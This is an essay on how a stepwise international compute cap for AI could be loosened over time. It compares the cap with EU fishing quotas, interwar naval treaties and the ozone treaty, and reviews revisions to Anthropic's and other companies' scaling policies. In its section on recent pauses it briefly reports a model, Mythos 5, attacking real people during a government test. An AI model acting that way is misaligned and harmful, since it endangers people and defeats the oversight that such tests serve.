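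A standard set outside the gate also helps. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people a year, based on the risks people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that society has agreed on no such threshold for AI, which leaves developers to set their own. They focus on military AI and sharply criticize both AI safety organizations and companies, but the gap they describe would also matter at a compute gate. Some AI companies have already revised their own thresholds. Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, reviewers would have little to compare a new model with except the last one they let through.

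## How step sizes and intervals get renegotiated

Even if reviewers never relaxed the standard for passing, governments could speed up the scheme by changing how far the cap rises and how often. Suppose they start with a twofold step every 12 months. After several good reviews they agree to triple the cap each time instead, and a few years later they shorten the interval to nine months. By the pace formula, yearly growth is then

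3^(12 ÷ 9) = 4.3

This is close to race pace, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold.

| Terms | Yearly growth | Time to double | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold every 12 months | 2.0 | 12 months | 32-fold |
| Twofold every 9 months | 2.5 | 9 months | 102-fold |
| Threefold every 12 months | 3.0 | 7.6 months | 243-fold |
| Threefold every 9 months | 4.3 | 5.7 months | About 1,500-fold |
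| Race pace | 5.0 | 5.2 months | 3,125-fold |

If governments made the two changes years apart, each would look small compared with the terms it replaced, and nobody would have to propose a return to race pace.

Governments could also use a renegotiation to slow down. The history of other bodies that repeatedly reset a limit gives some idea of whether governments would do so.

### Fishing quotas above scientific advice

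Fisheries ministers from the European Union (EU) meet each year to decide how much their fleets may catch from each stock, meaning the fish of one species in one area. Scientists at the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) first recommend a limit for each stock. The European Commission then proposes limits, and the ministers settle the final figures in about three days of closed negotiations. A stepwise compute scheme could easily end up working the same way, with politicians setting the final numbers after experts advise them.

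*Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the ministers' limits with the scientists' advice from 2001 to 2015. On average, the ministers allowed 20% more than the advice, or about 471,000 tonnes a year, and they exceeded it for roughly seven stocks in ten. The comparison counts a limit below the advice as equal to it, so caution about one stock doesn't cancel out excess on another.

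The gap narrowed from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but ministers set nearly the same share of limits above the scientists' advice.

Other studies cover different years and stocks. *Fisheries mismanagement* looked at 11 stocks over a longer period, and *Uncovering the EU member states most responsible for setting fishing quotas* continued the comparison to 2019. Saving Seafood (2019), an industry news site, reported figures from the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, on the limits ministers had just set.

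| Source | Years | Share of limits above advice | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fisheries mismanagement* | 1987–2011 | 68% | 33% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 2001–2015 | About 70% | 20%, falling from 33% to 7% |
| *Uncovering the EU member states* | 2001–2019 | About 60% | Fell from 39% to 10% |
| Saving Seafood | 2019 | 46% | 16%, up from 9% in 2018 |

The averages are not strictly comparable, because the studies cover different stocks and don't all calculate the excess in the same way.

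It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reform. The EU rewrote its fisheries law in 2002, and *Fisheries mismanagement* found no evidence that ministers made better decisions afterward. A second reform in 2013 set a 2020 deadline for fishing every stock sustainably. The share of excessive limits fell after that, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice*, but the EU missed the deadline. The gap had also been shrinking for years before 2013, so the second reform can't explain all of the change.

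Fish stocks have done better than the history of ignored scientific advice would suggest. The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) estimates that fleets were overfishing about 67% of the assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic in 2003 and 20% in 2023, but 31% in 2024. The European Commission (2025) says that 81% of the 2026 limits for the Atlantic and the waters between Denmark and Sweden follow the advice on sustainable catches. ClientEarth's *Unsustainable EU and UK fishing limits fail to bring struggling fish stocks* (2025) objects that negotiators again exceeded the advice for several of the stocks in the worst condition.

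Catch limits that follow scientific advice can still be too high if the advice is too generous. GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025) summarizes an article in *Science* by Rainer Froese and colleagues, who studied the western Baltic Sea. They found that ICES repeatedly predicted recoveries that never happened. The Commission often proposed limits above this optimistic advice, and the ministers usually approved them or went higher. In some years the ministers allowed fleets to catch more fish than the sea contained. Froese and colleagues call this an "overfishing ratchet", because each stage could push the limit up and hardly anyone pushed it down.

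Three scientists from Germany's national fisheries institutes, which take part in the advisory system that Froese criticizes, responded with a fact check. *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, 2025) describes the *Science* article as an opinion piece. The western Baltic is also an unusually bad case. The Commission reports no significant recovery in the Baltic as a whole, and says environmental conditions there have made the stocks less resilient to fishing.

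If Froese is right about the Baltic, a compute scheme could drift even if governments always followed their reviewers' recommendations. Observers who measured only the gap between the advice and the decision would miss the drift.

### Why ministers ask for more

Each EU country has a roughly fixed share of each fish stock, based on what its boats caught in the past. A minister who wants more fish for the national fleet therefore has to raise the total catch limit for everyone or persuade another country to give up some of its share. Raising the limit is much easier, since every other minister with a share also gains from it and the drop in fish numbers comes later.

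Ministers exceeded scientific advice most for Spain and Portugal, which faced the largest recommended cuts and both ended up with fishing limits 37% above the advice. Carpenter and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that ministers in the 1980s and early 1990s followed the advice closely only when scientists asked for small changes. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments were not about conservation, "unless of course you are arguing about another country".

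A single worldwide compute cap would have some of the same effect. The United States could not raise the cap for its own companies without raising it for Chinese companies too, so developers in both countries would lobby for the same increase. But a government that thought its rival would make better use of a higher cap would have a strong reason to refuse it, while fishing ministers don't usually fear what their neighbors will do with extra herring.

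The excess would also add up faster with compute. ICES reassesses each stock before it gives new advice, so a limit that was 20% too high one year does not automatically make the next one too high. A compute step multiplies the existing cap, including any earlier excess. If reviewers recommended doubling the cap each time and governments set it 20% above the recommendation, after nine steps it would be 5.2 times as high as if governments had followed the advice (1.2⁹). Even the 7% excess of 2015 would make it 1.8 times as high. Reviewers could avoid this by recommending a cap in FLOP instead of a step size.

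Matters get worse when the EU and the countries it shares a stock with fail to agree. Scientists recommended cutting the mackerel catch for 2026 by 70%, to 174,357 tonnes, according to Saving Seafood (2025). The EU proposed that limit to the regional fisheries body, whose members include Norway, Russia and Britain, but most members opposed it (European Commission, *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing*, 2025). When such talks fail, each country sets its own quota. This happened with mackerel from 2010 to 2014, so Carpenter and colleagues had to add up the national quotas to find the total.

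### Battleships between the wars

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are closer to an AI agreement in that the parties were military rivals limiting a technology each wanted. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and the British Empire each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. New ships of these types could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries stopped building them for ten years.

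The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a navy could have, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to solve the problem. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and all five countries extended the halt on battleships through 1936. The first successful renegotiation therefore tightened the limits. The Depression helped, since governments short of money were glad of a reason not to build.

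France and Italy would not accept the new totals for smaller ships, and Britain did not want to be bound while they kept building. The solution was Article 21, which became known as the *escalator clause*. If a party believed that an outsider's new ships had seriously affected its security, it could add tonnage without the other two's consent, as long as it told them how much more it needed and why. The other two could then add tonnage in proportion.

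In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap, which raised its 150,000-ton destroyer limit by 27%. The United States, which had the same limit, could keep an extra 40,000 tons too, and Japan could keep about 28,000. Building by countries outside the agreement had raised the limit for every country inside it, including Japan, which Britain had good reason to worry about.

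By then the treaty system was already ending. Japan wanted the same limits as Britain and the United States, but they refused. The Washington treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would continue after that unless a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Before that, according to Finke, several parties had committed violations, some of the treaty's terms and some only of its spirit. In January 1936 Japan walked out of the talks on a replacement.

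| Agreement | Limit on one battleship | Limit on a country's total |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Yes, for battleships and aircraft carriers |
| London, 1930 | Unchanged | Extended to smaller ships for three countries |
| London, 1936 | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns | None |
| Protocol of 1938 | 45,000 tons, 16-inch guns | None |

Britain, France and the United States signed the 1936 treaty without Japan. It contained another automatic increase, under which the 14-inch limit on guns would go back to 16 inches if any country from the Washington treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan did not, and the limit went up. Japan also refused to say what it was building, so in 1938 the three countries invoked a new escalator clause and raised the limit on a battleship's size by 29%. As they had guessed, Japan was building bigger battleships. Its *Yamato*, under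 construction since 1937, displaced more than 60,000 tons.

Blaming the escalator clauses for the collapse would be unfair. Japan left because it rejected its place in the ratio, and Britain might not have signed in 1930 without a way to respond to France and Italy. Finke counts the Washington treaty as a relative success, and it did hold back battleship building for 14 years. But each time a clause raised a limit, it was because another country was building, and no one had to show that larger fleets had become less dangerous.

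An AI agreement could well include something similar. Finke would let a country withdraw if an outsider was catching up, and the AI Futures Project would let the United States accept more risk if China accelerated. Both provisions may be necessary to get governments to sign, but they would also tie the permitted pace to that of the fastest country outside the agreement, as in a race.

### The ozone treaty that kept getting stricter

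The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that renegotiation can tighten limits. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. It first targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The earlier Vienna Convention of 1985 had committed governments to research but, as Finke notes, imposed no binding restrictions on emissions.

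| Decision | Target for developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Halve the use of the main CFCs by about 1998 |
| 1990 | End it by 2000 |
| 1992 | End it by 1996, and nearly all use of HCFCs, a milder substitute, by 2020 |
| 2007 | Cut HCFCs much faster on the way to 2020, and bring developing countries' deadline forward from 2040 to 2030 |

Within five years, the parties to the Montreal Protocol went from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to eliminate them, and then moved the deadline four years earlier. They have since tightened the controls on other chemicals several times.

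New scientific findings explain part of this. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and by 1988 they had strong evidence that CFCs were responsible. The treaty also requires expert panels to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, and the parties use these assessments when they review the limits. The technology panel was especially useful because it could tell governments which uses already had a workable replacement.

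Industry had also changed sides. In 1988 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced that it would stop producing them. It was developing substitutes, but these were more expensive, and customers would have little reason to switch while CFCs were still on sale. A stricter limit would create a market for the substitutes. Other large chemical companies were in a similar position.

The procedure helped too. To tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, the parties can make an *adjustment*, which becomes binding on all of them about six months after formal notice. National parliaments have to ratify the addition of a new chemical, but not an adjustment. The parties can vote as a last resort but have worked by consensus. If they can't agree, the existing schedule stays in force, so use of the chemicals keeps falling.

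Procedure and science alone would probably not have been enough, as the treaty's experience with methyl bromide shows. Farmers used this gas to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, but many American growers said they had no affordable alternative. The parties granted exemptions for "critical uses", which allowed the United States to use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. The same assessments and procedure led to a looser limit when an organized group stood to lose from a strict one. The exemptions shrank in later years as growers found alternatives.

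### What decides the direction

The naval powers and the ozone negotiators both started with tighter limits. The naval limits later loosened, but most of the ozone limits did not. Some differences between the agreements help explain why, and any plan to limit AI can be checked for them in advance.

| Limit | Who proposes a change | What happens without agreement | Who gains soonest from a looser limit |
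|---|---|---|---|
| Fish that the EU shares with outsiders | Any of the countries, on scientists' advice | Each country sets its own quota | Fishing fleets |
| Smaller warships, from 1930 | A party that feels threatened | It can build more anyway | Navies and shipyards |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Any party | The scheduled cuts continue | Users without a substitute |
| Compute, under Finke's plan | A new organization | The limit ends unless the parties extend it | AI developers |

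Who proposes the change seems to matter least. EU ministers start from a scientific recommendation every year and have usually exceeded it.

The power to block a change matters more, but it can either keep limits in place or leave none, depending on what happens if nobody agrees. When a country blocks a new ozone rule, the old cuts stay in place, whereas blocking a mackerel limit leaves everyone free to fish. A veto for the most cautious government would therefore slow a compute scheme only if the old terms stayed in force during a disagreement.

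Suppose two governments run the scheme, and at each renegotiation each independently has a 60% chance of wanting to go faster. If the current step size continues until both agree to raise it, the chance of a faster pace is 36% (0.6²). If the limit lapses unless both agree to renew it, the chance that at least one refuses is 84% (1 − 0.4²). Real governments would be more careful about ending an agreement than about enlarging a step, so the second figure is too high, but the difference between the two rules would still be large.

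Finke's plan is closer to the second rule, since deadlock after the first five years would end the limit. Finke wants the parties to decide, rather than the new organization alone, so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict. That works if every government fears the end of the agreement, but a government that would welcome it could bring it about by refusing to agree. The plan's four months' notice for leaving is also short compared with other treaties (at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one survey) and with the two years Japan had to wait.

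Who profits is the least encouraging consideration for a compute cap. Developers, chip makers and their investors would gain from a larger step almost at once, as fishing fleets do from a larger quota. No company is in the position DuPont was in, with a safer product that would sell much better if governments banned the current one. Some might come close: a company with unusually good algorithms could prefer a low cap that kept richer rivals from outspending it, and a company that sold safety tools could prefer a strict gate. But these interests are small today compared with the interest in training larger models.

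A cap can also rise so far that it no longer limits anyone. Froese and colleagues found that Baltic fleets often caught less than their quotas, because the last fish cost more to catch than they were worth. A cap that grew 4.3-fold a year would likewise grow faster than the supply of AI chips and eventually exceed what anyone could build. Developers would then move as fast as their chips allowed, even with the gate in place.

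### The dispute over Plan A

Under *Plan A*, countries would issue tradable permits for compute to cap its growth at one doubling a year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. This resembles a twofold step every 12 months, although the cap applies to total compute and not to single training runs. The plan gives much less detail about how governments would decide to change such limits.

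*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published in July 2026, calls *Plan A* "only half of a deal". *Plan A* explains in detail how each country could see the other's computing and, as a last resort, destroy it, but it gives no procedure for settling disagreements before that point.

The critique cites a dispute from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method because a model that gains new abilities in use could invalidate its earlier safety tests. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who "bargain and threaten" until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In the scenario, countries generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

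The critique argues that countries usually sign agreements so that the stronger one doesn't simply win. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes. Without one, governments might refuse to sign *Plan A*, since each would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy. A powerful rival also might not make wise decisions about safety. The critique adds that the lack of a tie-breaking rule probably isn't an oversight, because any rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China.

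Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He said he would adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one that worked. Even without one, he argued, countries that could see each other's research and had to "muddle through" case by case would be much better off than they are now. In the interview he compared the plan to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials kept in constant contact and worked out the details as they went. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to do the same for AI.

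The critic answered that the lack of structure itself made the deal harder to sign. The threat of destruction is also a poor substitute for a procedure. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence that an AI project has become dangerous would be disputed expert judgment. Friedman makes a related objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, that two governments can both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who sets the capability thresholds.

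Supporters put more weight on openness. *Planned Obsolescence's Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, argues that if outside scientists could see everything, they would agree much sooner on which practices were dangerous. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, in which the plan's authors answer another critic, adds that the public could check the evidence behind every ban. This is an advantage over the EU's fishing negotiations, where ministers bargain in private. But scientists also publish their advice on fishing, and ministers have openly set catch limits above it for decades.

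According to *Plan A*'s summary of the rule, if one country dislikes what another is doing, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Under that wording, a new method stays legal until the governments agree to ban it, so a deadlock favors the government that wants to use it. The threat to destroy data centers might make that government back down, but only if the other side seemed willing to lose its own data centers.

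Governments would find it easier to bargain over a step size than over a ban because they could meet in the middle, but repeated compromises could still raise the pace. Suppose the cap doubles every year, a step of 2, and at each renegotiation one government asks for a step 50% larger while the other asks to keep the current one. If they split the difference, the step grows by 25% each time, from 2 to 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 and then 4.9, which would bring the scheme back to race pace after four rounds. If the cautious government instead opened the first round by asking for no increase in the cap, a step of 1 against its rival's 3, the midpoint would be 2 and the step would not change.

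## What happened to AI companies' conditional pause commitments

No government has run a gate for AI training yet, but several AI companies have set a similar condition for themselves, promising to keep building more capable models only as long as their safeguards kept up. These promises were much weaker than a treaty because they were voluntary and each company judged its own compliance. They are still the closest real test of what happens to a safety condition when a company needs to meet it before proceeding with a valuable model.

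Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the first such promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy listed capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone produce a biological weapon, and the safeguards required for them. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to delay the models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

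The policy had steps of a kind, since Anthropic had to repeat its full tests each time *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) rose fourfold, or after a fixed period of other improvements. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Eight revisions in under three years

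Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. The table lists the main changes, based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or dropped | Redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; a fixed safety buffer; automatic safeguards for models that can act autonomously | Safeguards, as results to achieve instead of specific measures |
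| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programs | The promise to define the next level's tests in advance | AI research threshold, split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Protection against some insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | The pause commitment; stronger security for future models | AI research thresholds, merged into one |
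| 3.1, April 2026 | None | None | AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can request an outside review | None | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | None | None | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff | AI research threshold |

Version 2.0 came a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the required buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute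 between a model and a dangerous capability.

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk. It responded to the third by tracking such gaps, but in the other three cases it changed the rule. The longer interval is easy to defend, because the company had found that a three-month cycle forced teams to rush. The change to the buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic replaced the fixed number with informal estimates because nobody could yet predict reliably how much warning a test would give, but that uncertainty is a reason for a larger buffer.

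The May 2025 change was small, but Anthropic made it just before first using its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The security part of that standard was meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, but it already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

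Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that ASL-3 addressed the danger of large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a way of talking a model out of its restrictions, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument concerns the danger the standard guarded against, but Anthropic cited no new evidence about insiders and could probably have made the same argument when it first wrote the standard.

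Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite for version 3.0, has said that people disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some believed that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal a model. He considers that goal unrealistic for the time the company had. So Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 if it had kept the broader standard and read it strictly.

### The rewrite of February 2026

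Version 3.0 removed the language that committed Anthropic to pause. The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

The new policy has one list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, and another of what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Security strong enough to keep well-resourced state hackers from stealing a model's weights is now only on the second list. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had none, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear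 lead.

They also note that Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

Version 3.0 raised the threshold for AI research considerably. Under the previous version, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 kept only the higher of the two old thresholds, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry make a strong argument for safety at that point.

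Anthropic removed the lower threshold in late February 2026, just as it was becoming relevant. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, even though it considered the threshold uncrossed. After the removal, the next model did not have to be assessed against the old threshold. The change was not a sudden response to Opus 4.6, since Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since February 2025.

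Anthropic has redefined the remaining threshold twice since then. A model now crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more compute and threefold from better algorithms. At double the rate, two years of growth would happen in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year.

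Under the July 2026 revision, the doubling has to show up in the overall pace. Suppose progress from other sources slowed so much that effective compute would grow only threefold a year without AI's help, and AI brought growth back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress (3² = 9), but the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives little sign of that. The definition is coherent, but it would let AI do a very large share of the research before anything happened under the policy. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

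### The zone of ambiguity

A second reason for the rewrite, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0, was that nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. The company had expected crossings to be clear, so that it could show governments the evidence and ask them to act, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead.

Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the models are safe. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model would help a real person make a weapon. To find out, Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory. The results of this kind of research remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the studies ended.

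When Anthropic was unsure about biological risk in May 2025, it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky says that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A supporter of gates could find it encouraging that the company treated an unclear result as a reason to add protection. But Anthropic says these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and it was able to keep selling its models, whereas the next level might have required it to pause.

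### Karnofsky's account of the incentives

Karnofsky says that if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds for weapons or AI research, its own policy would require a pause or slowdown that could do it enormous damage. He thought the public would gain little in return, because other developers would carry on and few people would find the evidence alarming. At Anthropic, he therefore felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

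This is valuable evidence because it comes from someone who saw the pressure from inside and helped invent this kind of policy. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since it presents dropping a commitment as a way to make risk assessments more honest. The argument could still be right, because a company that will lose billions by announcing bad news has a reason not to find any, and removing the penalty removes that reason. But it also removes the commitment to pause, the consequence that made such a finding matter.

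Karnofsky concludes that such policies work best when their goals are ambitious but achievable. One such goal was making models hard to jailbreak. It required work from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without the policy. But he saw no plausible way to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years except by pausing or by slowing down so much that it amounted to the same thing. He says staff preparing for that level of protection felt less urgency than before, because the goal was daunting and abstract.

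He also says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim. He and others had hoped that companies' policies would become a model for regulation. Regulation has since required some companies to publish safety frameworks, but not to pause when their safeguards fall behind.

### Exceptions for careless competitors

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which the company widened before dropping the promise. Williams and Freund trace the wording in a footnote. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From 2024 it might loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would also press the US government to act.

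Other companies wrote similar exceptions:

- **OpenAI:** Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would stay more protective than the competitor.
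- **Google DeepMind:** In its framework of February 2025, it said that whether it adopted the safeguards might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.
- **Meta:** Its framework of the same month asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model that added nothing to what people could already do with existing tools would not count.

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three, but they still depend on a comparison with what is already available. Suppose one company's careless release creates a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each later release with equally weak safeguards adds 0.1%. Each of the next ten companies can truthfully say that it adds only a tenth of the original risk, but together they double it. The escalator clauses in the naval treaties loosened limits in the same way.

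Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also makes stricter behavior depend on competitors. The company promises to delay development as needed in two situations involving models above the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained.

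Neither situation looks likely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a clear lead would be unusual. The second condition fails if even one competitor lacks a strong case. If each of four competitors independently had a 70% chance of having one, the chance that all four did would be 24% (0.7⁴), and Anthropic would also need evidence that they did.

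### A promise its maker could rewrite

Critics of version 3.0 argue that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the conditions whenever a pause becomes inconvenient. Some of them had made plans believing the promise was binding. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

The procedure for changing Anthropic's policy supports the critics' argument. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect, whereas a country leaving Finke's proposed agreement would have to give four months' notice.

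Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to defend it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that any added risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also stress that the company kept every existing safeguard and weakened only its commitments about the future.

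That last point is true of version 3.0, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Anthropic dropped the buffer after its tests had failed to establish it, narrowed the security standard just before it applied, and removed the lower AI research threshold when it could barely rule out having crossed it. It says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It kept the safeguards it had found manageable. A conditional commitment never leads to a pause if the company removes each requirement before it would force one.

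The rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. Anthropic must now also publish safety goals and grade its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find jailbreaks. But an outside review of a risk report is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a model is above the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Williams and Freund warn that the company will mostly be evaluating its own work, and that competitors may copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

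### Pauses without a promise

Anthropic has paused training more since it dropped its conditional pause commitment than it is known to have done while the commitment was in force. In the summer of 2026, it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including Mythos 5's attack on real people during a British government test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after incidents with its own models (Nolan, 2026).

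In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Lotz, no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had separately held back the general release of new models because its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough.

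These decisions count against the view that a company would lose too much by stopping unless its rivals stopped too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have thought the delay would cost little.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Most progress continues because research carries on while the training run is delayed. A gate that delayed training runs but not research could have the same weakness.

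Nobody outside Anthropic can say what would end the delay, either. Amodei has said the company will extend it if he and his colleagues aren't satisfied with their progress by January. Their judgment may lead to a good decision, but they haven't published a standard that outsiders could use to tell whether the model had passed.

### What would carry over to an agreement between governments

A binding agreement would remove much of the excuse of competition. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). A worldwide compute cap would roughly meet that condition. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful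 AI first. An agreement that included China would answer that objection only if each side trusted the inspections, and companies could still use countries outside the agreement as an excuse.

A treaty wouldn't make tests more informative, so the ambiguity would remain. Governments would have to decide in advance how to treat unclear evidence, and that choice could matter more than the step size. Suppose half of all reviews find clear evidence of safety, 10% find clear evidence of danger and 40% are ambiguous. A cap that can double at each yearly review would typically double nine times in ten years, a 512-fold rise, if ambiguous results count as passes, but five times, a 32-fold rise, if they count as failures.

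A fixed interval between compute increases would help with one cause of the ambiguity. Anthropic's laboratory studies fell behind because the company kept releasing new models. Under a cap, reviewers could wait for a slow trial to finish before letting anyone train a larger model, unless governments made the interval shorter than the trial.

Declaring that a model had failed would still be expensive, but the reviewers wouldn't lose money themselves, so they would be better placed than Anthropic's staff to do it. However, they would depend on developers for much of their evidence, unless outside assessors worked inside the companies. A refusal would also cost their governments some money, for example in lost tax revenue.

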